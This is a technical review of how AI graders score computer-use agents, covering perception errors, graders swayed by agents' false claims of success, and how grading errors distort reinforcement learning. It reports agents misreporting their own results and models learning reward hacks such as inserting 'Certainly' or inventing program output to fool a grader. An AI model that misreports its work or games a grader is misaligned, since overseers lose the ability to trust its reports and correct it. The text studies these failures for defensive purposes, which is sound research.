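It is unclear how far the result applies to stronger graders. Sun and colleagues varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen and found no clear trend in accuracy for any of five graders. But the extra screenshots could also supply missing evidence, which may have offset the distraction. Wan and colleagues avoided this by always including the decisive screenshot.

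### How well do current models read images?

Models newer than most of these graders still misread images that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, and visual perception errors accounted for 73% of their 5,552 wrong answers. The models made 58,752 attempts, so about 7% of attempts ended in a perception error.

Of the models' wrong answers, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element. Errors this small can easily lead a grader to the wrong grade, because a task may depend on one digit, one row of a spreadsheet or the last few characters of a line. Some small models also worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer, much as GLM-4.5V did with the decimal separator.

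Perception was also the largest problem in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgments about images. It accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the image implied but did not show. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. Evidence can therefore be hard to find within one image as well as across a long run.

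Neither test asks models to grade an agent, so the percentages do not apply to graders. Of GLM-4.5V's 53 errors, more were due to reasoning or missing knowledge than were visual errors. Grading a run requires more reasoning and knowledge than answering a simple question about an image.

People also misread images, and different models tend to miss different things. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with people on questions about images. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, 261 were answered correctly by all eleven strong models, and only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of them. Every model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people got wrong. All eleven strong models correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the people got right.

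## Does the grader trust the screen or the agent's account of it?

Graders do look at the screen, but when they judge whole runs, removing the agent's text record changes their verdicts far more than changing the screenshots does. Much of this reliance on the record is reasonable, because it contains facts that the screenshots leave out. The agent's commentary is riskier, since it can lead a grader to accept a result that the screen contradicts.

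In one failed run from *OSReward*, the agent had to run "git status", a command that lists the changed files in a programming project. Neither the command nor any output appeared in the terminal, but the grader gave more weight to the agent's account of its work than to the missing evidence. Sun and colleagues trace the leniency bias to the same tendency to trust the agent's account over the screen.

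### Changing one input at a time

Each grader normally receives the full text record and the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking each click. Sun and colleagues changed or removed one part of this input and graded the same runs again to see what affects the verdict. They used twelve graders for the main comparisons.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and the last two | less than half a point | 5–7% |
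| No red circles | no loss | 5–7% |
| No agent reasoning, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No agent reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing changed, grader run again with random sampling | stable | 6–9% |

Removing the text flipped about three times as many verdicts as any change to the images. The image changes flipped no more verdicts than a rerun with nothing changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the text drives the verdict.

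The rerun is a slightly unfair comparison, however, because it used random sampling, whereas in the other tests the grader always chose its most probable next token. Repeating one of those tests unchanged should flip few verdicts, so most of the 5–7% is probably due to differences in what the grader saw. The flips went in both directions and canceled out in the average.

The flips also suggest that the text misleads graders fairly often. A verdict is either "success" or "failure", so each flip either makes a correct verdict wrong or corrects a wrong one. If removing the whole record flips 22.7% of verdicts and lowers accuracy by 7.2 points, it must make about 15% of verdicts wrong and correct about 8%. For the average grader, that is roughly 150 and 80 of the 1,019 runs. Removing only the reasoning makes about 7% wrong and corrects about 5%. Some of these flips might occur with any change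 to the input, but the agent's reasoning seems to mislead graders almost as often as it helps them.

The link to leniency is less certain, because these figures measure overall accuracy. If the agent's claims cause the leniency, removing them should reduce false successes in particular.

### Sensitivity to text is not neglect of the image

Even a perfect grader would do worse without the text record. Sun and colleagues found that the drop in performance was several times larger on websites, where the text an agent types often shows what it was trying to do. Suppose an agent booking a table enters the date on the first page of a form. If the last five screenshots show only later pages, the list of actions may be the grader's only evidence of the date.

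The image tests were also much milder than the text tests. Sun and colleagues removed all the text but always left at least one screenshot, and the last few screens of a run often look much the same. A fairer comparison would remove every image or replace them with images from another run.

*RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behavior by computer-use agents, compared grading with and without screenshots. The screenshots generally made little difference, except in tasks that involved office software, where the interfaces are complex, or user accounts, where the grader needed the image to see where the agent meant to click and type. But these graders were judging risk, including what the agent intended, which is often clear from its words. A grader judging whether a task succeeded is more likely to need the screen.

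The best evidence on single steps comes from *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a grader on 1,795 web steps. A small model proposes four actions for each step, and the grader estimates the probability that each is right. The system uses the highest-scoring action if its score is high enough, and otherwise a larger model chooses the action. Mao and colleagues varied the grader's input while keeping the larger model's share of the steps roughly constant.

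| What the grader receives | Steps the system gets right |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, earlier actions and proposed action | 66.6% |
| Same, without the earlier actions | 64.6% |
| Same, without the screenshot | 63.1% |
| Same, with the agent's reasoning added | 62.5% |
| Same, with a screenshot from another task | 60.8% |

This grader uses the image, since the wrong screenshot hurt its performance more than having none. But it could tell right actions from wrong ones fairly well without any image, partly because its text input listed the buttons and fields it could choose from.

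Adding the agent's reasoning hurt the grader's performance slightly more than removing the screenshot did. Mao and colleagues explain that a fluent justification makes a wrong action more convincing. But the reasoning came from a weak model whose actions were right only about 43% of the time, and a stronger agent's reasoning might be more useful. The grader also judged actions before the system carried them out, so it couldn't compare the resulting screen with what the agent expected.

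### When the account is false

A clean way to test a grader's trust is to leave the images unchanged and add a false statement. Zhao and Yang did this in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (October 2026), using short clips of robots handling objects. The grader had to say whether the robot was moving toward its goal or away from it. Zhao and Yang added one line to the prompt that said the task was advancing and was presented as an entry from the robot's log.

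A clip counted only if it showed the robot losing progress and the grader recognized this from the frames alone. The grader also had to give the opposite answer when the frames ran backward. Without this check, it could have guessed from the clip's length or its place in the recording.

| Grader | Clips judged correctly | Flipped by a false progress line | Flipped by a neutral line | Flipped when run again |
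|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

Here the text added no facts that could justify a change of verdict. The graders had judged the motion correctly, then changed their verdicts because of one sentence. The effect on Gemini was small and nearly vanished on the 56 clips that all three graders had judged correctly. False claims that the whole task was complete, selected because they had worked once, flipped 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts but had no detectable effect on Gemini.

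Grading a robot clip resembles grading a GUI step because in both cases the grader compares images over time, decides whether the change helped, and may read text from the system it is judging. But screens often show the answer in words, such as "off" beside a switch, which should make a false account easier to refute. Zhao and Yang also supplied the frames at low detail. However, a GUI agent's account is much longer and more specific than a generic log line, so it may be more persuasive. The study is therefore good evidence that a grader can abandon a correct visual judgment, but weak evidence of how often GUI graders do so. More direct evidence comes from Khalifa and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhao and Yang, who found that changing only a web agent's stated reasoning makes graders mark more failures as successes.

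How much a false report of success sways a grader varies a lot between models. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, tested graders on 109 generated videos, 59 of which lacked an event the user had asked for, such as a woman drinking from the mug she holds. Without any text, three open Qwen models accepted 7% to 19% of the failed videos. With a log that reported success, they accepted 78% to 90%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose only from 12% to 14%, and the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change on the smaller sets they graded.

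Strong models may still have this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than these models and was the most affected by the progress line in the robot test, though its low reasoning effort and the low image detail may explain part of the difference.

A false report of success had little effect on Xu's open models when a real video plainly showed a different action, and the large effects came from near misses. If the same holds for screens, the agent's account will mislead graders most on small or ambiguous details, which they are also most likely to misread. False reports of failure, however, made the open models reject most of the correct videos even when the action was obvious.

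Better vision alone may not solve this. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that graders comparing two answers to a question about an image tend to prefer the more informative answer. They are worse at judging the answers than at recognizing what the image shows.

### Should the grader get the text?

Withholding the text record removes useful evidence, but supplying it means a false account can mislead the grader. Zhao and Yang tried warning the graders that the log might be inaccurate and telling them to judge from the frames. With this warning, the false progress line flipped only one of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts, down from 32. But the graders also responded less to true logs. On clips that showed lost progress, a true log raised Gemini's accuracy by 11.7 points over a neutral line without the warning, but gave no gain with it. Qwen's gain shrank from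 18.6 points to 12.5.

That loss may not matter in the robot test, because the logs only stated the answer, but a GUI agent's text record adds facts. Warnings to graders may also work less well for GUI agents. The prompt in *OSReward* already includes warnings that the history may wrongly claim success and that listed actions may not have worked, yet most graders are lenient. In Xu's test, the open models still accepted 41% to 63% of the failed videos after being told to ignore the log.

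A more promising compromise is to show the grader the agent's actions but withhold its reasoning. In *OSReward*, withholding the reasoning lost only 1.8 of the 7.2 points that the full text added, and Mao and colleagues' grader did better without the reasoning. The actions are also more trustworthy because they record what the agent attempted, while the reasoning includes its account of what it achieved.

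An action list can also mislead, as in *WindowsWorld*, where Li and colleagues found results hidden behind another window. If the user asked a question, the agent's final answer is part of the work, so the grader has to read it.

Existing graders receive different parts of the agent's record. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WebVoyager grader receives the agent's final answer but not its action history, while WebJudge receives the actions but not the answer.

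Xu proposes choosing the evidence separately for each requirement. The grader would use only images to check what happened on the screen, and only the log to check whether the agent followed a required procedure. In Xu's tests, an open model judged four procedural requirements from the log with 89% to 100% accuracy, about as well as when it also had the video. Separating the evidence is harder for GUI steps, because judging a click often requires knowing both what the agent clicked and what changed afterward.

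A less strict rule lets the grader read everything but limits how it can use the agent's claims. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates these claims from evidence of the software's state, such as a screenshot taken after an action. The grader can use a claim to decide where to look, but cannot treat it on its own as proof that the agent met a requirement. The grader can also inspect files and databases, so its results do not show how much this rule contributes.

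### Describing the screen before reading the account

A model can also describe the image before seeing the agent's text, then compare its description with the text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this on 499 images of scenes that defy common sense. Each image came with a question and a false sentence that supported the answer one would normally expect.

In their method, one call to the model receives the image and the question and writes a description. A second call receives the description, the question and the false sentence, but not the image. It is instructed to prefer a confident description over text that contradicts it, but may rely on the text when the description is uncertain.

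| Model | Image and text together | Description alone | Describer also sees the text | Text withheld until the second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Adding the second call improved on the description alone for all six models tested, by 20 to 44 points, though part of the gain may come from turning a long description into a direct answer. Withholding the text from the describer helped GPT-5.1 a lot but made Kimi-K2.5 worse, and Qwen3-Instruct did best when given everything at once. When another model wrote the false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with image and text together, and three of the four models tested did better with that combination than with the two-call method. A developer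 would therefore need to test the two-call method on their own grader and agent before relying on it.

These were single images chosen to provoke conflict, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on GUI steps. Some GUI graders use related designs. Wan and colleagues' judge agent, described earlier, gives the model that inspects a screenshot only the image and a question. Rosset and colleagues score a checklist once from the actions alone and again with screenshots, so that a disagreement can expose a false claim. When the two scores disagree, the evidence from the screenshots takes precedence. Their grader reports far fewer false successes than WebVoyager or WebJudge, but they attribute this to the whole design, which also includes better checklists and better screenshot selection.

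The description can be wrong, and a second model that never sees the image cannot correct it. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a grader compares several runs of the same task using descriptions that a VLM wrote from the screenshots. In a photo-editing task, the VLM missed a minus sign and reported that the agent had set the color vibrancy to 17.0, when the screen showed −17.0. In another case, the descriptions of a worse run sounded so reasonable that the grader chose it over a better one.

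## How does a misread screen become a wrong training signal?

When a grader misreads the screen, it can give an action the wrong score, and reinforcement learning uses that score to make the agent more or less likely to repeat the action. Random errors mostly slow training down, but errors that favor a particular behavior can teach the agent that behavior, even if the grader is usually right. The best evidence for this comes from language models trained on math and code, where researchers can plant grading errors and still know the correct answer.

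### One misread switch in a group of four

GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, gives run *i* with score *r*ᵢ the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / group spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In the invented laptop task, the agent must make sure that updates do not download automatically, and the switch is already off. Suppose the agent attempts it four times. It leaves the switch alone in runs 1 and 2, which succeed, and clicks it in runs 3 and 4, which fail. The grader gives a 1 for success and a 0 for failure.

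| What the grader does | Run 1 (good) | Run 2 (good) | Run 3 (bad) | Run 4 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every screen correctly | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Misreads the switch in run 3 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Misreads the switch in runs 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a run only if the agent clicked the switch | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In the second row, the advantage of run 3 goes from −1 to +0.58, so training now encourages every action in it, including the harmful click. The error also affects the runs that the grader judged correctly. The two successes lose almost half of their encouragement, and run 4 gets a heavier penalty.

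In the third row, the grader makes the same mistake in both failed runs, so all four scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from this task. A grader could produce the last row if it cannot make out the small switch and scores each run by whether the agent used the relevant control. Training then pushes the agent toward the wrong click.

### How much signal survives random errors?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens on average when a grader makes mistakes at fixed rates. Let FN be the share of good runs it rejects and FP the share of bad runs it accepts. They define

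*J* = 1 − FN − FP

and show that the average advantage of good runs exceeds that of bad runs by

gap = *J* / σ,

where σ is the spread of the scores the grader actually gives. If it accepts a share *q* of all runs, σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

The formula follows from how the grader accepts runs and how accepted runs are scored. The grader accepts good runs more often than bad ones, by a margin of (1 − FN) − FP, which is *J*, and an accepted run's advantage is always 1/σ higher than a rejected run's.

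When *J* is above zero, training shifts the agent toward good runs. At zero, the grader accepts good and bad runs equally often, and the agent drifts without improving. Below zero, the grader accepts bad runs more often than good ones, and the agent gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting test results while training a small model to write Python programs. The model improved when *J* was above zero and got worse when it was below.

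*J* equals success recall plus failure recall minus 1, so it is also easy to calculate from figures given earlier. The next table uses the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured in *OSReward* and assumes that 70% of the agent's runs are bad.

| Grader | Source of its error rates | *J* | Advantage gap | Bad runs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | none needed | 1 | 2.18 | 0% |
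| Claude Opus 4.8 | all runs | 0.80 | 1.68 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | hard runs | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | all runs | 0.46 | 0.98 | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | hard runs | 0.003 | 0.03 | 70% |

At its full-set rates, Qwen3-VL-30B accepts more than half of the failures, and most of the runs it accepts are failures. It still preserves 45% of the perfect grader's gap, because almost all the runs it rejects are failures. An accepted run gets +0.69 and a rejected one −1.44, so the agent learns mainly from the rejections.

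On the hard runs, this grader would accept every run in a group of eight, the size that Wan and colleagues used for training, about 89% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups. In most of the remaining groups, it would reject a single run. Because the advantage is divided by the group's small spread in grades, that run gets a heavy penalty of −2.65, although the chance that it is bad is only 74%, compared with 70% for a run picked at random.

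These figures assume that every verdict is a yes or a no, and that every good run has the same chance of being rejected and every bad run the same chance of being accepted, independently of the other runs. The formula gives an average over many runs, and the result for a real group of eight will vary around it. The 70% is illustrative, and an agent in training may produce runs that are easier or harder to grade than those in *OSReward*.

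### Slower learning or a worse agent?

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as *J* is positive, random errors change how fast the agent learns but not how good it finally becomes. At the full-set rates in the table, an agent graded by Claude Opus 4.8 would initially learn about 77% as fast as with a perfect grader, and one graded by Qwen3-VL-30B about 45% as fast.

The slowdown can grow later in training. If a grader never rejects a successful run, the few remaining failures stand out sharply, and the share of runs that fail shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of training time. If the grader rejects any fixed fraction of successful runs, that share shrinks only in inverse proportion to training time, because the wrong rejections keep the spread of grades from shrinking.

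Reaching the same final level may therefore take more training than a developer can run. Training on GUI tasks is slow, and Wan and colleagues stopped after 75 updates.

Even in theory, random errors can lower the agent's final accuracy. Many training setups include a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from moving too far from the original model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that random errors lower final accuracy when this penalty is used. The errors weaken the training signal but leave the opposing penalty unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of grading errors, reconciles this result with Rad and colleagues' conclusion by pointing out that theirs holds without the penalty. Wan and colleagues trained without one, so random errors would mainly slow training in their setup.

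Leniency also seems to do more harm than strictness at the same *J*. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, the final score was 20.8 with an error-free grader. At *J* = 0.3, it was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false failures and 14.6 when they were mostly false successes. The gap formula can produce such a difference. Suppose again that 70% of runs are bad. A strict grader that rejects 60% of the good runs and accepts 10% of the bad ones gives a gap of 0.76. A lenient grader that rejects 10% of the good runs and accepts 60% of the bad ones gives a gap of 0.65. This puts GUI agents at a disadvantage while most runs are bad, because their graders are mostly lenient. Once most runs are good, the lenient grader gives the larger gap.

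### Two ways to use step grades

So far, each run has had a single score. Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge also scores each step, from −0.15 for a harmful wrong action to +0.15 for completing a subgoal. In their default method, the reward for a run is

*R* = *S*_traj + (*w*/*N*) × (sum of the step scores),

where *S*_traj is the score for the whole run, *N* is the number of steps and *w* is a weight, which they set to 2. GRPO compares *R* across the group, and every step in a run gets the same advantage. They average the step scores so that a run cannot earn more just by being longer.

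They also tested a variant that adds each step's own score once more. The reward for step *k* is then *R* + *w* × *S*ₖ, where *S*ₖ is that step's score, and the method compares this reward with the rewards of all steps in all eight runs.

Suppose a run has 20 steps, and the grader scores one of them too high by an amount Δ. With the default method, the reward for the run rises by (2/20) × Δ, or 0.1Δ, and each of the 20 steps gets that increase. With the variant, the misgraded step gains 0.1Δ + 2Δ = 2.1Δ, which is 21 times its error under the default method, and the other 19 steps gain 0.1Δ each.

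| Grader's mistake | Δ | Default: change at every step | Variant: change at the misgraded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a harmful action for a completed subgoal | 0.30 | +0.03 | +0.63 |
| Takes a harmful action for a neutral one | 0.15 | +0.015 | +0.315 |
| Does not notice that the agent ignored an error message | 0.05 | +0.005 | +0.105 |

The laptop example belongs in the first row, because the grader believes that the click turned automatic downloads off.

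GRPO then divides by the spread, so even a small error can matter if the runs are nearly tied. An error of 0.03 shifts a run's advantage by about 0.1 if the group's spread is 0.3, but by about 1 if the spread is 0.03. In the second case, the error can easily change which run looks best.

The default method dilutes correct step grades as much as incorrect ones, so it is not necessarily safer. If the grader catches a harmful action, the default method discourages the 19 other steps as strongly as the harmful one. The variant puts more of each grade's effect on the step being graded, whether the grade is right or wrong. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the variant gave no consistent gain over the default.

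With the default method, a misreading probably distorts the training signal mostly through *S*_traj. SeekJudge bases both kinds of score on the same timeline of the run, so one false reading can affect both. If the grader wrongly judges the task complete, the score for the run could rise by 0.5 or more on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, far more than 0.03.

The gap formula is for verdicts on whole runs, so it doesn't apply directly to step scores. As a rough comparison, SeekJudge-9B caught 33% of the wrong steps on CUAStepBench and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct ones, which would give its step grades a *J* of about 0.29.

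### Misreadings are not random

A grader that cannot make out a small gray switch will probably misread it every time. Random errors would partly cancel over many runs, because a grader that wrongly accepted one run may well reject a similar one later. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a grader on the same input flips only 6–9% of its verdicts, so many of a weak grader's mistakes must recur.

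*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a grading error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the task or on what the model wrote. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so the error rate can change during training.

A misreading that affects every run of a task in the same way is fairly harmless in GRPO. If the grader adds the same amount to all eight scores, subtracting the average removes it. Wan and colleagues relied on this when they adapted their scoring to reinforcement learning. They dropped two of their seven measures, including whether the goal is feasible, because these depend only on the task and so can't distinguish one run from another. A shared misreading does harm when it keeps the agent from learning something it should have, as in the third row of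 the laptop table.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines automatic tests for grading programs that have persistent errors on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaky tests raised the training score by about eight points, while accuracy on new problems barely changed. The models did not learn to exploit the tests further over 800 steps.

Misreadings are dangerous when they depend on what the agent does. Egashira and colleagues planted grading errors of this kind while training two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and kept reasoning mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 86% under a correct grader. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". The model began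 to write code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct answers and negative if it tends to appear in wrong ones. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly died out, but rare ones with a positive value could spread along with the correct behavior.

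The planted error most like a misreading was accepting near misses, answers within a certain distance of the correct one. A GUI grader that overlooks a minus sign or the last digit of a number makes a similar mistake. By about training step 50, the grader in the experiment was accepting almost every wrong answer, and training stalled because nearly all scores were the same. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final result was worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model steadily toward answers that were too high or too low.

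Systematic false failures did much less damage. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at the sums.

### A good error rate can hide a bad incentive

An invented example shows why *J* cannot detect this problem. An agent has to change a setting in a form. In 90% of its runs it works carefully, and 60% of those runs succeed. The grader judges every careful run correctly. In the other 10% the agent closes the form without saving. These runs always fail, but the grader misreads the last screen and accepts them all.

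Of every 100 runs, 54 succeed and 46 fail, and the grader wrongly accepts 10 of the failures. The grader's *J* is 0.78, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's on the full *OSReward* set. The average advantage is 1.63 higher for successful runs than for failed ones, so the formula predicts that the agent will learn well.

But the agent can choose how carefully to work, though it cannot simply choose to succeed. Careful runs earn an average score of 0.6, and careless ones always earn 1. Their average advantages are −0.08 and +0.75, respectively, so each update makes carelessness more likely. As careless runs become more common, the false-success rate rises and *J* falls. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift as the agent changes, in which case their formula describes only the current moment.

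Whether a careless method spreads depends partly on how quickly training makes the agent's careful work reliable. Once careful runs nearly always succeed, the careless method has little advantage left, which may be one reason why rare harmful triggers died out in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. On hard tasks, careful work takes longer to become reliable, so a bad habit has more time to spread.

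### Is an imperfect grader good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report more optimistic results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed every verdict in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of the groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one point of the score without errors, and with 30% it was within about two. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

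The result makes sense given how Plesner and colleagues added the errors. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage, as in the last row of the laptop table. If this happens at random in 20% of cases, the wrong updates cancel some of the right ones, and the average update keeps 60% of its strength in the right direction. They drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they note that this does not model persistent blind spots. A grader that always confuses clicking the switch with turning it off pushes the model in the wrong direction every time.

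Their other tests are less encouraging. Reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, a larger loss than reversing 20% of whole groups caused. They also replaced the automatic tests with a model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, the score then fell to 0.652 while the scores that grader gave kept rising. Both graders recognized more than 90% of the correct results, but more of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. Each grader had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

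Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while false successes that the model can learn to trigger make training plateau or collapse. Errors it cannot trigger erode accuracy gradually or have little effect. This explains why some studies find grading errors tolerable and others find them destructive. Those that found them tolerable mostly flipped verdicts at random, while a prominent study that found them destructive used wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes.

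The synthesis is more useful for judging misreadings, because they are rarely random. But its evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Random errors can also do serious harm. One Qwen model scored 72% on a math test after training with the verdicts reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

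Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grading for agents. *DigiRL* and *SeekJudge* did train GUI agents on a model's verdicts, but neither separated the effects of random errors from those of systematic errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader is wrong, some of the lost signal is recoverable. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each score *r* with

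(*r* − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

With Qwen3-VL-30B's rates on the full *OSReward* set, an accepted run would count as 1.00 and a rejected one as −1.16. Bad and good runs would then average exactly 0 and 1, respectively, as they would with a perfect grader.

This change alone has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because the formula only shifts and rescales the scores, and GRPO removes both effects when it subtracts the average and divides by the spread. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the spread that correct scores would have had and divide by that instead. Another option is Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the spread.

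The method needs both error rates, and measuring them requires examples with known answers. In the math tests, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and altered half of the answers to make them wrong. Getting such examples for GUI agents would take a lot of human work. The 1,019 labeled runs in *OSReward* took about 800 hours. The error rates may also change as the agent changes.

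*J* must also be clearly above zero. At Qwen3-VL-30B's rates for the hard runs, *J* is 0.003, and the formula would turn an acceptance into +5 and a rejection into about −328, so a single wrong rejection could dominate an update. With 1,500 examples, the estimate of *J* could also be off by 0.11, which is far too much to tell whether *J* is positive.

In math, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points with a strict grader that rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. In programming, with a lenient grader that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points. The tasks differ too much to attribute the smaller gains to leniency alone, but most GUI graders are more like the lenient grader.

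More fundamentally, the correction works only on average. In the earlier form example, it would still give every careless run the same score as a success, because the formula uses one pair of error rates regardless of what the agent did. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested such corrections against false successes that a model can learn to trigger. A related correction failed on wrong reference answers that followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

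Egashira and colleagues had more success by sometimes switching to a perfect grader. Using it once every ten steps let their models get past most plateaus. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and the models usually kept the trigger behavior and combined it with correct answers.

### When accepted failures become examples to imitate

Filtering data for imitation doesn't compare runs within a group, so a shared misreading that would cancel out in GRPO harms training here. If the grader misreads the switch in both failed laptop runs, both go into the training data, and the agent learns the wrong click and the false statement that automatic downloads are now off.

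The last column of the *OSReward* table shows what share of runs would be failures after filtering, if 70% were failures beforehand. Based on each grader's error rates for the full set, filtering would reduce the share to 22% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 56% with Qwen3-VL-30B. Based on Qwen3-VL-30B's error rates for the hard runs, the share would stay at 70%. Sun and colleagues warn that a single grader would pass its bias on to the whole dataset.

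Even a few bad examples can matter if reinforcement learning follows. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from examples of another model's work, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to exploit the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four exploited it little or not at all.

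## Do agents trained on imperfect step grades still improve?

In five studies of GUI agents, agents improved when they trained on a model's step grades, and they usually ended up slightly ahead of agents trained on rules alone, often by only a few tasks. None of the studies varied how well the grader reads the screen, so they cannot show how much better the agents would have become with a grader that misread less.

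### SeekJudge against the rules

Wan and colleagues trained some agents on the rule-based checks that come with OSWorld and others on a model's grades. They used two base agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and three groups of OSWorld tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. They trained a separate agent for each combination, using 12 to 24 tasks for training and 12 to 23 others for testing.

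The agent trained for 75 updates and attempted every test task three times after each 15 updates. The test scores reported below are averages over all these attempts. Success was always measured with rule-based checks, regardless of the reward used in training.

| Reward used in training | Success on training tasks | Test success, UI-TARS | Test success, Qwen3-VL | Test success, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
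| Rule-based checks | 51% | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| SeekJudge | 44% | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |
| CUAJudge | 42% | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 30% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |

SeekJudge's agents scored 3.3 points higher on the test tasks than the rule-trained agents. They did worse on the training tasks, which is unsurprising because the rule-trained agents had been rewarded for passing the check that measured success there. The same kind of check measured success on the test tasks, so SeekJudge's lead there cannot come from a test that favors what SeekJudge rewards.

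These test scores do not include the untrained agents. But Qwen3-VL-8B's success on the training tasks, measured by the rules, rose by 9.5 points during training with SeekJudge and by 16.0 points with the rule-based reward.

Before training, Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 rule-labeled runs to fit the formula that turns SeekJudge's scores into a reward. When they repeated one of the six settings with a formula fitted on other data, test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still well above the 30.4% from rule-based training. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such fitting, so the comparison with them somewhat favors SeekJudge.

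### What so few tasks can show

SeekJudge was ahead in five of the six settings, with differences ranging from −2.5 to +8.4 points. With 23 test tasks, a lead of 3.3 points is less than one extra task per agent, and even the largest lead is just under two.

Wan and colleagues give the average lead a standard error of 1.15 points. They repeated three training runs and found that test success had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and averaging over six settings reduces this to 1.15. This covers only the random variation from repeating the same experiment on the same tasks. Treating the six settings as a sample of possible settings gives a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval for the average lead of roughly −0.7 to 7.3 points.

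SeekJudge was probably about as good a reward as the rules, and perhaps better. It is less clear whether this would last with more training. SeekJudge's agents led at all five checkpoints, but the rule-trained agents were still improving steadily, and an average over checkpoints depends on how fast agents learn as well as how well they perform at the end.

### Why missed errors may do little harm

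SeekJudge-9B worked as a reward even though it caught only a third of the wrong steps on CUAStepBench. The main reason is probably that step grades are a small part of the default reward, and SeekJudge is much better at grading whole runs. Its F1 for whole runs was 85% on OmniGUIRewardBench, a test set labeled by rule-based checks.

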